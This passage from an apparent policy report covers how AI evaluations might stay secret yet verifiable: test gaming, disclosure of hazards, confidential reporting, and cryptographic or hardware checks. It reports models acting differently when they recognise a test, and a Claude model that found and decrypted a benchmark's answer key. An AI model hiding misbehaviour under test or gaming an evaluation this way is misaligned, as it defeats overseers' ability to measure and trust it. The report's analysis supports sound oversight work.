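- They could buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, or tidy their balance sheets for the day of the test.
- Many of them might buy the same underrated assets, so that they would all lose money together.
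- They might neglect their own risk models and copy the regulator's, which Barr calls a "model monoculture".
- They would object to every feature of the models that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them.

Barr also warned that a long annual consultation would make the models slow to change, and that nobody could withdraw the details once they were disclosed. According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

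One of these predictions soon gained some support. In February 2026 the board kept existing capital requirements in place until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had feared, because banks would be holding capital against out-of-date risks. But a one-year pause during a change of system is weak evidence of permanent stagnation.

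The board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Federal Reserve estimates that year-to-year swings in capital requirements will fall by about half, with no material effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The same report quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, who considers the test increasingly hollow and would no longer use it to set capital requirements. The banks' trade associations had sued for more openness in 2024. In early December they decided to drop the case (中财网, 2026, *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*).

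Nobody yet knows whether banks will game the published models. The one defence left in the rules is that the board can still change the imaginary recession each year, much as an exam can have a published syllabus but new questions. This protects against banks that prepare for a single scenario, but not against banks that exploit a lasting error in the models.

### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows what can happen when the tested party can recognise the test. American regulators measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, software in some Volkswagen diesels monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the car switched on its full emission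 controls. On the road it turned them down and produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

Outside researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator ran further tests and found that emissions were still over the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, so the deception had gone on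 for about six years.

The published speed sequence made the cheating easier. But the emission limit was also public, so the researchers could compare their readings with it and tell that something was wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency responded by adding tests that manufacturers could not predict, and kept the limits public.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

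A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When the company suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the ordinary test results somewhat understated the model's misbehaviour.

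*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), also by Anthropic, describes a model that went further. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its owners published the answers in encrypted form. On two questions, the model gave up the ordinary search and began to suspect it was being tested. It worked out which test it was taking, found the public code for decrypting the answers, and used it. No one had instructed it to cheat or forbidden it to look for the answer key.

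Keeping the questions secret would have prevented this, but it does little to stop a model from recognising a test, because the model reads the question during the test and can notice that it looks artificial. Secrecy helps only indirectly, by keeping descriptions of tests out of the training data of later models, which could learn from them what a test looks like. More realistic tests and records of the model's behaviour in real use, the equivalent of driving the Volkswagen on the road, address the problem better.

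### Questions, criteria and results

These problems are reasons to withhold questions and answers until the evaluator has finished using them. After that, it can publish the old set, much as Epoch's lead mathematician suggested for FrontierMath, and write a new one. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions in advance, to prove later that it had not altered them.

The case for secret criteria is much weaker than the case for secret questions. A developer may know that its model must not help with nerve agents, but it cannot train the model on the answers to questions it has never seen. It may neglect hazards that the criteria leave out, but then the evaluator should add them, and outsiders can suggest additions only if they can read the criteria. Even if the developer knows the exact pass mark, it is hard to aim for without seeing the questions, unless the developer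 gets many attempts.

Hiding a score from the public doesn't stop a developer who knows the score from using it to train to the test. A score on a test of 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits of information, while a pass or fail is one bit. Publishing a single final score therefore reveals very little about the questions, whereas privately giving a developer the scores of 27 variants could reveal 27 times as much. The individual answers and logs reveal far more, so an evaluator has good reason to withhold them if it wants to reuse its questions.

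An evaluator worried about wear should therefore limit how many scores it gives each developer, and publish how many it gave. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants at a time, which in the earlier example would reduce the gain due to luck from about 3 points to 1.3. If readers know how many variants the developer tried, they can correct for that gain themselves.

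## Dangerous details, trade secrets and candour

An evaluator can publish its sealed questions once it has finished using them. Other material may need protection for longer: details that would help an attacker, a company's trade secrets, and things people told the evaluator in confidence. These appear in different parts of an evaluation, so a good reason for keeping one part secret may not apply to another.

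### What a capability report can give away

A report on whether a model can help people make biological weapons or break into computers can be useful to an attacker even if it contains no instructions. It might reveal which model is most helpful, which stages of the work a model can handle, or what kind of request gets past its safeguards.

Facts that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. One report might mention the stage of a task that defeats most beginners, another might praise a certain model's skill at that stage, and a third might describe a gap in that model's safeguards. Someone who reviewed each report separately would find nothing alarming. Suppose an attack requires four pieces of knowledge, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of working out each one. The attacker then has about a 6% chance of getting all four. Each published piece doubles this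 chance, to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. The fourth publication raises the chance the most, by 50 percentage points, although its content is no more dangerous than that of the first.

Whoever clears a report for publication therefore needs to know what others have already published. This gives evaluators a reason to share a reviewer for hazardous details, but they could still test models separately.

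| Part of the evaluation | What an attacker could learn | What the evaluator could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which hazards nobody checks | The hazards covered, and roughly how much ability is too much |
| Method | How to get the most out of a model on a dangerous task | The type of test, who took part and how many attempts they had |
| Raw results | Working steps, and the points where the model still fails | Totals and margins of error |
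| Findings on safeguards | Requests that get through | The number and severity of the weaknesses, and whether the developer has fixed them |
| Verdict | Which model is worth stealing or misusing | The verdict, after a delay if the model is unreleased |

Publishing the verdict gives away little once a model is on sale. The American testing centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 roughly followed the pattern in the right-hand column. In a comment to NTIA, ARC, the research organisation from which METR later split off, wanted developers that test their own models to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they look for, how they test for them, and what they would do if they found them. A developer could do this in outline without releasing any dangerous answers.

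### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether to reveal weaknesses. In 2002 the computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that under ideal conditions it makes no difference to security whether everyone can read a program's code. The argument runs as follows:

1. After *t* hours of testing, a given bug remains undiscovered with probability e^(−*Et*), where *E* is larger for bugs that are easier to find.
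2. A large program has many bugs, some much easier to find than others. Under standard assumptions, the program's failure rate after *t* hours of testing and repair is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the program ten times as reliable.
3. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders have done all their testing with the code and only the attackers have to work without it, the attackers' success rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*).
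4. If the defenders also had to test without the code, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ. The two effects cancel, and the rate is *K*/*t* again.

If λ is 7, a bug that took ten minutes to find now takes over an hour, for attackers and defenders alike. Some readers took this as a claim that open systems are never better than closed ones, as Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complained. The result is more useful as a guide to what tips the balance in practice. Anderson's 2002 paper discusses several such factors:

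- **Delay.** Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write and distribute a fix. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them.
- **The owner's incentives.** Anderson's team had often seen companies keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One company had nine months' notice before publication and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.
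- **Who looks where.** A program may seem reliable to one tester and then fail quickly when another tries it, which is a reason to have many testers. But volunteers may neglect a dull component that a hostile government would study closely.
- **Many rare flaws.** Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 of them, and so has only a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found.
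- **Free-riding.** Users benefit from each other's bug reports, so each of them does too little testing.

The safeguards of AI models probably have many rare flaws, because people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways. If so, fixing one published example would protect very little, and attackers could use the example until it was fixed. An evaluator could instead publish how long its testers took to find a weakness. Customers would learn more about the safeguards from this, and attackers would gain less.

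An evaluation also differs from Anderson's ideal case because the evaluator can report a flaw to the developer privately. Publication then doesn't help the developer find the flaw, but it can warn customers and other developers with the same problem, and press a developer that has done nothing to act.

Evidence suggests that this pressure works. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that software makers responded quickly to disclosed flaws, but that disclosure also brought more attacks. In a 2010 study, Arora and other researchers estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

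A vendor's press release carried by TMCnet (2020) reported a contrary result. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, and concluded that releasing attack code before a fix existed did not make companies treat fixing the flaw as more urgent. The studies may not conflict, since working attack code differs from a description of a flaw, and Kenna studied the security of corporate networks while Arora's team studied software makers. If both are right, the evaluator can get most of the benefit by announcing that a flaw exists, without publishing a working attack.

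### Why AI may be harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the disclosure practices of software security. Publishing details of a danger helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it. A software fix often takes a few weeks to write, removes the vulnerability completely and spreads automatically over the internet.

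Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the lock system. Some viruses have no vaccine. The design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country build a nuclear bomb but not defend against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits social habits that cannot be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as holding developers accountable, which make up much of the case for transparent evaluation.

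They also pointed out that publication helps people in the middle range of skill most. The least skilled can't use the information, and the most skilled could have found it themselves. Where that range lies depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight helps experts, while code and finished tools help people who could not have built them. Publishing the general result but withholding the tools therefore keeps many potential attackers from using the research. This protection has probably weakened since 2020, because a person of modest skill can now ask an AI model to turn a general description into working code.

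By this reasoning, evaluators should treat biological and cyber findings differently. If a model can break into a certain kind of software, the software's owners can fix the flaws, so the details can become public after a delay. But the details of how a model helps with a pathogen that has no treatment may never become safe to publish. How people get the model also matters, because a developer can repair the safeguards on its own servers for all users at once but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

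### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, tested how well a planned delay works. An attacker could use the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, to run code on a website's server without logging in. One of them appeared only if a request hit PHP's memory limit at a specific moment, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

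*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. A small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). In August 2026, researchers at a company called Calif used restricted-access OpenAI models to discover that attackers could exploit the flaws. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that OpenAI and the security company Wiz were among those that verified the discovery.

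The PHP Foundation and its partners then kept the flaws secret while they prepared fixes and got them to the largest web hosts. One fix took months because the project made decisions by consensus and had too few specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The flaws leaked a day before the planned disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), and the project brought its release forward to 21 October. By then attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws for four days, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

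Whittaker considers the delay a success because the big hosts had their fixes in time and the feared mass break-ins did not follow. That may be right, but the flaws were also hard to exploit, so there might have been few break-ins anyway. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the flaws had been a real emergency.

The people who knew the secret also disagreed about when to act. Chainguard, a software security company, gave its customers the fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up and that releasing the fixes early was wrong. However, Amazon reported some exploitation before the disclosure, which partly supports Chainguard's concern even if its own evidence was weak.

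The two years before August are a stronger argument against secrecy than the leak is. A few people had privately judged the bugs harmless, and with no deadline to make them look again, that judgement stood until someone used better tools. Publishing the bugs in 2024 might have led to an earlier fix or an earlier attack, but a fixed publication date would at least have forced a decision.

Outside scrutiny still mattered after the release. Two days later, somebody disclosed another serious flaw that had no fix yet. In November the project repaired seven critical flaws, one of which remained because the fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

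The leak also shows that a secret is harder to keep when more people share it. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. An AI evaluator that has to warn many software owners before it publishes should therefore plan to keep the delay short. It could tell the developer and the affected owners at once, announce on a fixed date that the problem exists, and release the details once most people have the fix.

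### Trade secrets and how much an evaluator needs to see

A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it. A model's weights, its training methods and the names of its developer's customers can qualify. A poor safety score generally doesn't, since a rival can't build anything with it, although an unreleased model's score could reveal how far its developer has got. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to keep a model's internals and training records from the public, and perhaps to delay some results until release, but it is a poor reason to hide the evaluation's verdict or criteria.

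It is harder to decide how much the evaluator itself should see. Companies fear leaks to competitors, but Goyal and colleagues point out that a determined rival can already learn some of a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data and imitate it with only a paying customer's access. Withholding the model's internals from evaluators therefore protects companies less than it may seem to.

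Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
- **Manipulation.** The probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input.
- **Lies.** The probe judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. In the training examples, researchers had told the model to deceive the user about facts that it otherwise got right.

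They then varied the probe's access to the model, the amount of data and the computing power. A probe received only the model's answer, the answer and a numerical score behind it, or both of these and the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its computation. They measured data by the number of queries or conversations, and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

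For the last two tasks, performance means how well the probe separates dishonest answers from honest ones. It is measured on the same scale as in the sepsis study, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
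| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Performance rises from 50% to about 69% on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies | 4 language models | 13 points from the first hidden layer, at most 1 from each further layer | 17 points without hidden layers, 6 with them | At most 3.5 points with the most data |

The differences make sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's answers, so an evaluator can measure it by collecting more of them. But a yes-or-no answer contains no sign that the developer swapped it, and the probe did no better than guessing, however many answers it had. Detecting a swap required access to the stages between the question and the answer.

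For lies, adding one hidden layer to the probe helped more than increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 conversations. The probe reached 92% with one hidden layer and 100 conversations, 90% with no hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, and 98% with one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations.

A company and an evaluator could use results like these to negotiate access. If the aim is to measure fairness, the company could offer more queries and keep its internals closed. To detect lies, the evaluator might need one layer's activity but not the weights. The case for access is strongest where the evaluator suspects the company of tampering with the answers, because the company's assurances are least reliable then. A dishonest company could also try to fake the internal data, though faking several layers consistently would be harder.

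The numbers themselves should not go into a contract. The classifiers took only five inputs and learned from artificial data. Training the probes required the right answers, which the researchers had but a real evaluator often lacks. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the results, just as choosing the best of many leaderboard entries does.

The lie detectors also did badly on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 99% to 67%, and on one kind of lie they did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made this worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to their training examples. An evaluator that tested its lie detector only on familiar kinds of lies would be far too confident in it.

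None of the three tasks measured whether a model could help make a weapon or evade its developer's control. The study also did not test access to weights or training records, which may matter more for such questions. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Companies might be more willing to grant such access if technical methods let evaluators run tests without seeing the secrets themselves.

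### What people will admit in confidence

An engineer may suspect that a safeguard doesn't work but have no document that proves it. The evaluator will learn of the suspicion only if the engineer speaks up, and the engineer may fear losing their job or harming colleagues. The company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Both have reason to tell more to an evaluator that keeps what they say confidential.

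In NTIA's consultation, an insurers' association and the software industry warned that publishing internal assessments would discourage companies from examining themselves thoroughly. These groups represent companies that would have to publish, and their warning was a prediction rather than a measured effect. NTIA accepted that the pressure of publication could be counterproductive, but also noted that companies may go easy on themselves when they do the evaluating, a problem that confidentiality would not solve.

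A legal duty can sometimes replace candour. Makers of antidepressants gave their unfavourable trials to the US Food and Drug Administration because the law required it. But a law can compel a company to hand over only what somebody has recorded. Evaluators still depend on people's willingness to talk about doubts, near misses and mistakes that nobody else noticed.

American aviation has a separate channel for such information. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after the crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

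The aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
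2. Analysts read it, contact the person if they need more information, and warn the authorities of urgent hazards.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.
4. They put many of the anonymous accounts in a public database.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days.

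The same industry is far more open after an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, publishes its findings, its reasons and much of the evidence. By law, it may publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The rule on lawsuits addresses a problem also raised in NTIA's consultation, where one commenter suggested that auditors who could be sued for false assurance should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions.

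ASRS has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how much confidentiality increases reporting, because people who report also gain protection from penalties. Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the senders from punishment. In the first year, reports of aircraft getting too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, and controllers sent 980 reports of all kinds. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be credited to confidentiality alone.

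These systems suggest that candour requires secrecy about who spoke, and sometimes about their exact words. The need for candour does not justify hiding the evaluator's criteria, its verdict or the lessons it draws. It is also a reason not to give one body every role. People may hesitate to admit a weakness to an agency that can stop their product, so the FAA had a different body collect the reports. If an AI evaluator advises on whether a model may be released, an independent body could likewise collect reports from developers' staff.

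Anonymity would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A detailed account of a failure might narrow its source to a team of ten. The body collecting reports might have to combine several cases or wait before publishing, and staff who report would need legal protection in case colleagues recognised them.

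An AI evaluator should also be careful about publishing totals. When Denmark's count of close approaches went up, the most likely explanation was that controllers had started reporting incidents that were already happening. Similarly, if an evaluator published how many problems each company's staff reported, the most candid company could look the most dangerous.

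## Ways to check a result without revealing everything

An evaluator can keep its test questions secret beforehand and still prove that it didn't change them. A developer can prove, without handing over the weights, that its model produced certain answers. Some methods use cryptography or special computer chips, and others rely on people, such as a second reviewer with a security clearance.

### Committing to a test in advance

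Suppose an evaluator wants to keep a test of hacking ability secret but also to assure outsiders that it won't change the rules after seeing the score. It can publish a commitment, which works like a sealed and dated envelope:

1. The evaluator puts the questions, answer key, grading rules, threshold and planned number of runs into a file, *F*.
2. It picks a long random number, *r*.
3. It feeds both into a hash function, *H*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, *c* = *H*(*r*, *F*). With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint is 64 characters long.
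4. It posts *c* in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, runs the test and announces the verdict.
5. Later it gives *F* and *r* to a reviewer, or publishes them once it has retired the questions. Anyone who has them can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log.

Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible thresholds and see which one matched.

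Suppose the file sets the danger limit at 60 and the model scores 63. An official who wants to release the model might claim that the limit was always 65, but opening the file would expose the lie. Some other frauds are harder to catch.

| Fraud | Does opening the file expose it? |
|---|---|
| The evaluator moves the threshold, drops questions or changes the answer key after the test | Yes |
| It posts fingerprints of several versions and opens the convenient one | Only if reviewers ask about every fingerprint in the log |
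| It runs the test ten times and reports one score | Only if the file fixes the number of runs and someone checks the records |
| It invents the model's answers | No |
| It leaks the questions to the developer beforehand | No |
| The developer submits a safer model than the one it sells | No |

An evaluator might also refuse to open the file, but everyone would see the refusal. If it needs to correct an honest mistake after the test, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, it can post a new fingerprint and report the score under both versions.

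The US government could use this method without declassifying anything. If the National Security Agency posted a new fingerprint whenever it changed its secret criteria, outsiders could see whether the criteria had changed between one company's evaluation and the next. A judge who read the criteria in private could confirm that they were the ones in force at the time.

A reviewer can check a test without seeing all of it. The evaluator can fingerprint each question, combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and publish that one. With 1,000 questions, the evaluator can then prove that a particular question was in the original set by revealing it along with ten other fingerprints. A reviewer could pick 50 questions at random and leave the other 950 secret. If 5% of the questions are faulty, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer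 still has to recognise the fault.

Evaluators can protect answers in a similar way, by publishing each question with only a fingerprint of its answer. A developer can then check whether its model's answer is right, but doesn't learn the right answer if the model was wrong. *Hashmarks* proposes a protocol for doing this on sensitive subjects, in which experts supply the knowledge and an auditor packages it. Short answers are again vulnerable to guessing, because a computer can quickly try a million of them.

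### A secret test on a secret model

Secure hardware can stop a developer from reading the questions when they arrive at its servers, which a commitment doesn't do. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software is running there.

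Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around this hardware:

1. The sealed environment starts up from public software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions and test code.
3. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result.
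4. It publishes a signed record that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code.
5. When customers later use the model in another sealed environment, they receive proof that the reply came from the model that got that result.

The last step would catch a developer that submitted one model for testing and sold another.

The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It had to use ordinary processors, which produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. The paper reports that this cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the same kind of processor without the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five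 times.

Limited memory also forced them to compress the model. The compressed copy answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, while the full version, run on the graphics chip, answered 58.9%. An evaluator testing a compressed copy for dangerous abilities might therefore pass a model that should fail.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken into such environments before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so people can choose which attestation to believe. If each of three systems had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that someone could forge the result on all three would be 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one leaks the model or the questions would rise to 14%.

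### The Gemini pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software called PySyft for this kind of joint work. In 2024 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used it for a trial run that involved no secret material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was a small sample of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) presents that trial as one of two case studies. The other concerned social media recommendation algorithms.

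In the first trial with real secrets, in the summer of 2026, two evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, used unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and the design was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts or the responses.

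Normally each side would read the other's code to check that it couldn't secretly send anything out, but both sides' code contained trade secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how each side could instead black out parts of its code, as long as those parts called only operations from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could therefore approve code it couldn't fully read.

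The pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using approved operations, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

The last of these is the most serious. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the pilot, states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That depends on Google having run its cloud as described, and Google is the party the arrangement is supposed to keep out. Using another company's cloud would be more convincing, but Google would then have to trust that company with its weights. Hazy Research, a Stanford group that ran private chats on Microsoft's secure machines, likewise acknowledged in *Mind the Trust Gap*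 (2025) that its demonstration required trust in Microsoft's closed software.

Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to measurements from the chip maker Nvidia. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, and it should fall if the parties can reuse them. Flash-Lite is small enough to fit on one graphics chip. The team next aims to use encrypted clusters of chips, which larger models need.

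AVERI reported its results to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is. The pilot was still good evidence that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other during a test.

Similar tools can let evaluators check other private material. EleutherAI's *Third party evals* describes a demonstration in which outside evaluators queried a private training dataset without getting access to the sensitive data. An evaluator could use this method to check whether a model's training data included the evaluator's own questions.

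### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to benchmark scores. The developer commits to its model's weights, runs the model on public questions, and produces proofs that those weights gave those answers. It then packages the proofs into a certificate of the score, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

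The developer needs both the model and the questions to make the proof, so this method cannot keep a sealed test hidden from the developer. It suits public questions or questions the evaluator is about to retire.

Proving a run of a large model used to take too long to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another system took 104 seconds on ordinary processors for just 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

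| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (Qwen2.5-32B) | About 111 tokens a second, in batches |
| Length of text | Up to 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
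| What it checks | Every token of the reply | One token by default, or every token by a looser standard |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and the proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 such answers would cost about $64 and keep one chip busy for about 26 hours, a small expense for a safety evaluation. But an agent in the governments' joint hacking tests could process 2.5 million tokens or more, far more than the longest text either system has handled.

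Sable's proofs also leak a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights entirely. A developer with a secret model would reach that number in 19 runs of a 1,000-question test. FlashProve avoids the leak, but one commitment to the weights can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. A follow-up design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), has no such limit.

Both systems prove results about a slightly altered version of the model. Language models normally use approximate arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 83.2% for the original. The certificate applies to the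 model customers use only if the developer also serves them the converted version.

A proof takes less computing power if it checks only part of the calculation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the whole calculation in milliseconds, then reveals a single path through the network for checking. The proof has to include the weights along that path, so it doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep every weight secret.

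| | Commitment | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The test file and a random number | The encrypted model, questions and grading code | The model and the questions, which the developer can see |
| What comes out | A fingerprint, and later the file | A result and a signed record of what produced it | A score and a proof that anyone can check |
| Whom outsiders must trust | The evaluator, to run the test and report it truthfully | The chip maker, and often the cloud company | Nobody for the calculation, if the cryptography and software are sound |
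| Main cost | Almost nothing | Legal work and code review | Computing power |
| Use on large models | Works for any size | Small commercial model tested | Proofs of short texts from a 400-billion-parameter model |

Only secure hardware hides the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator at the same time. An evaluator could combine it with a commitment so that reviewers could read the questions later.

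### Reviewers who may see the secret

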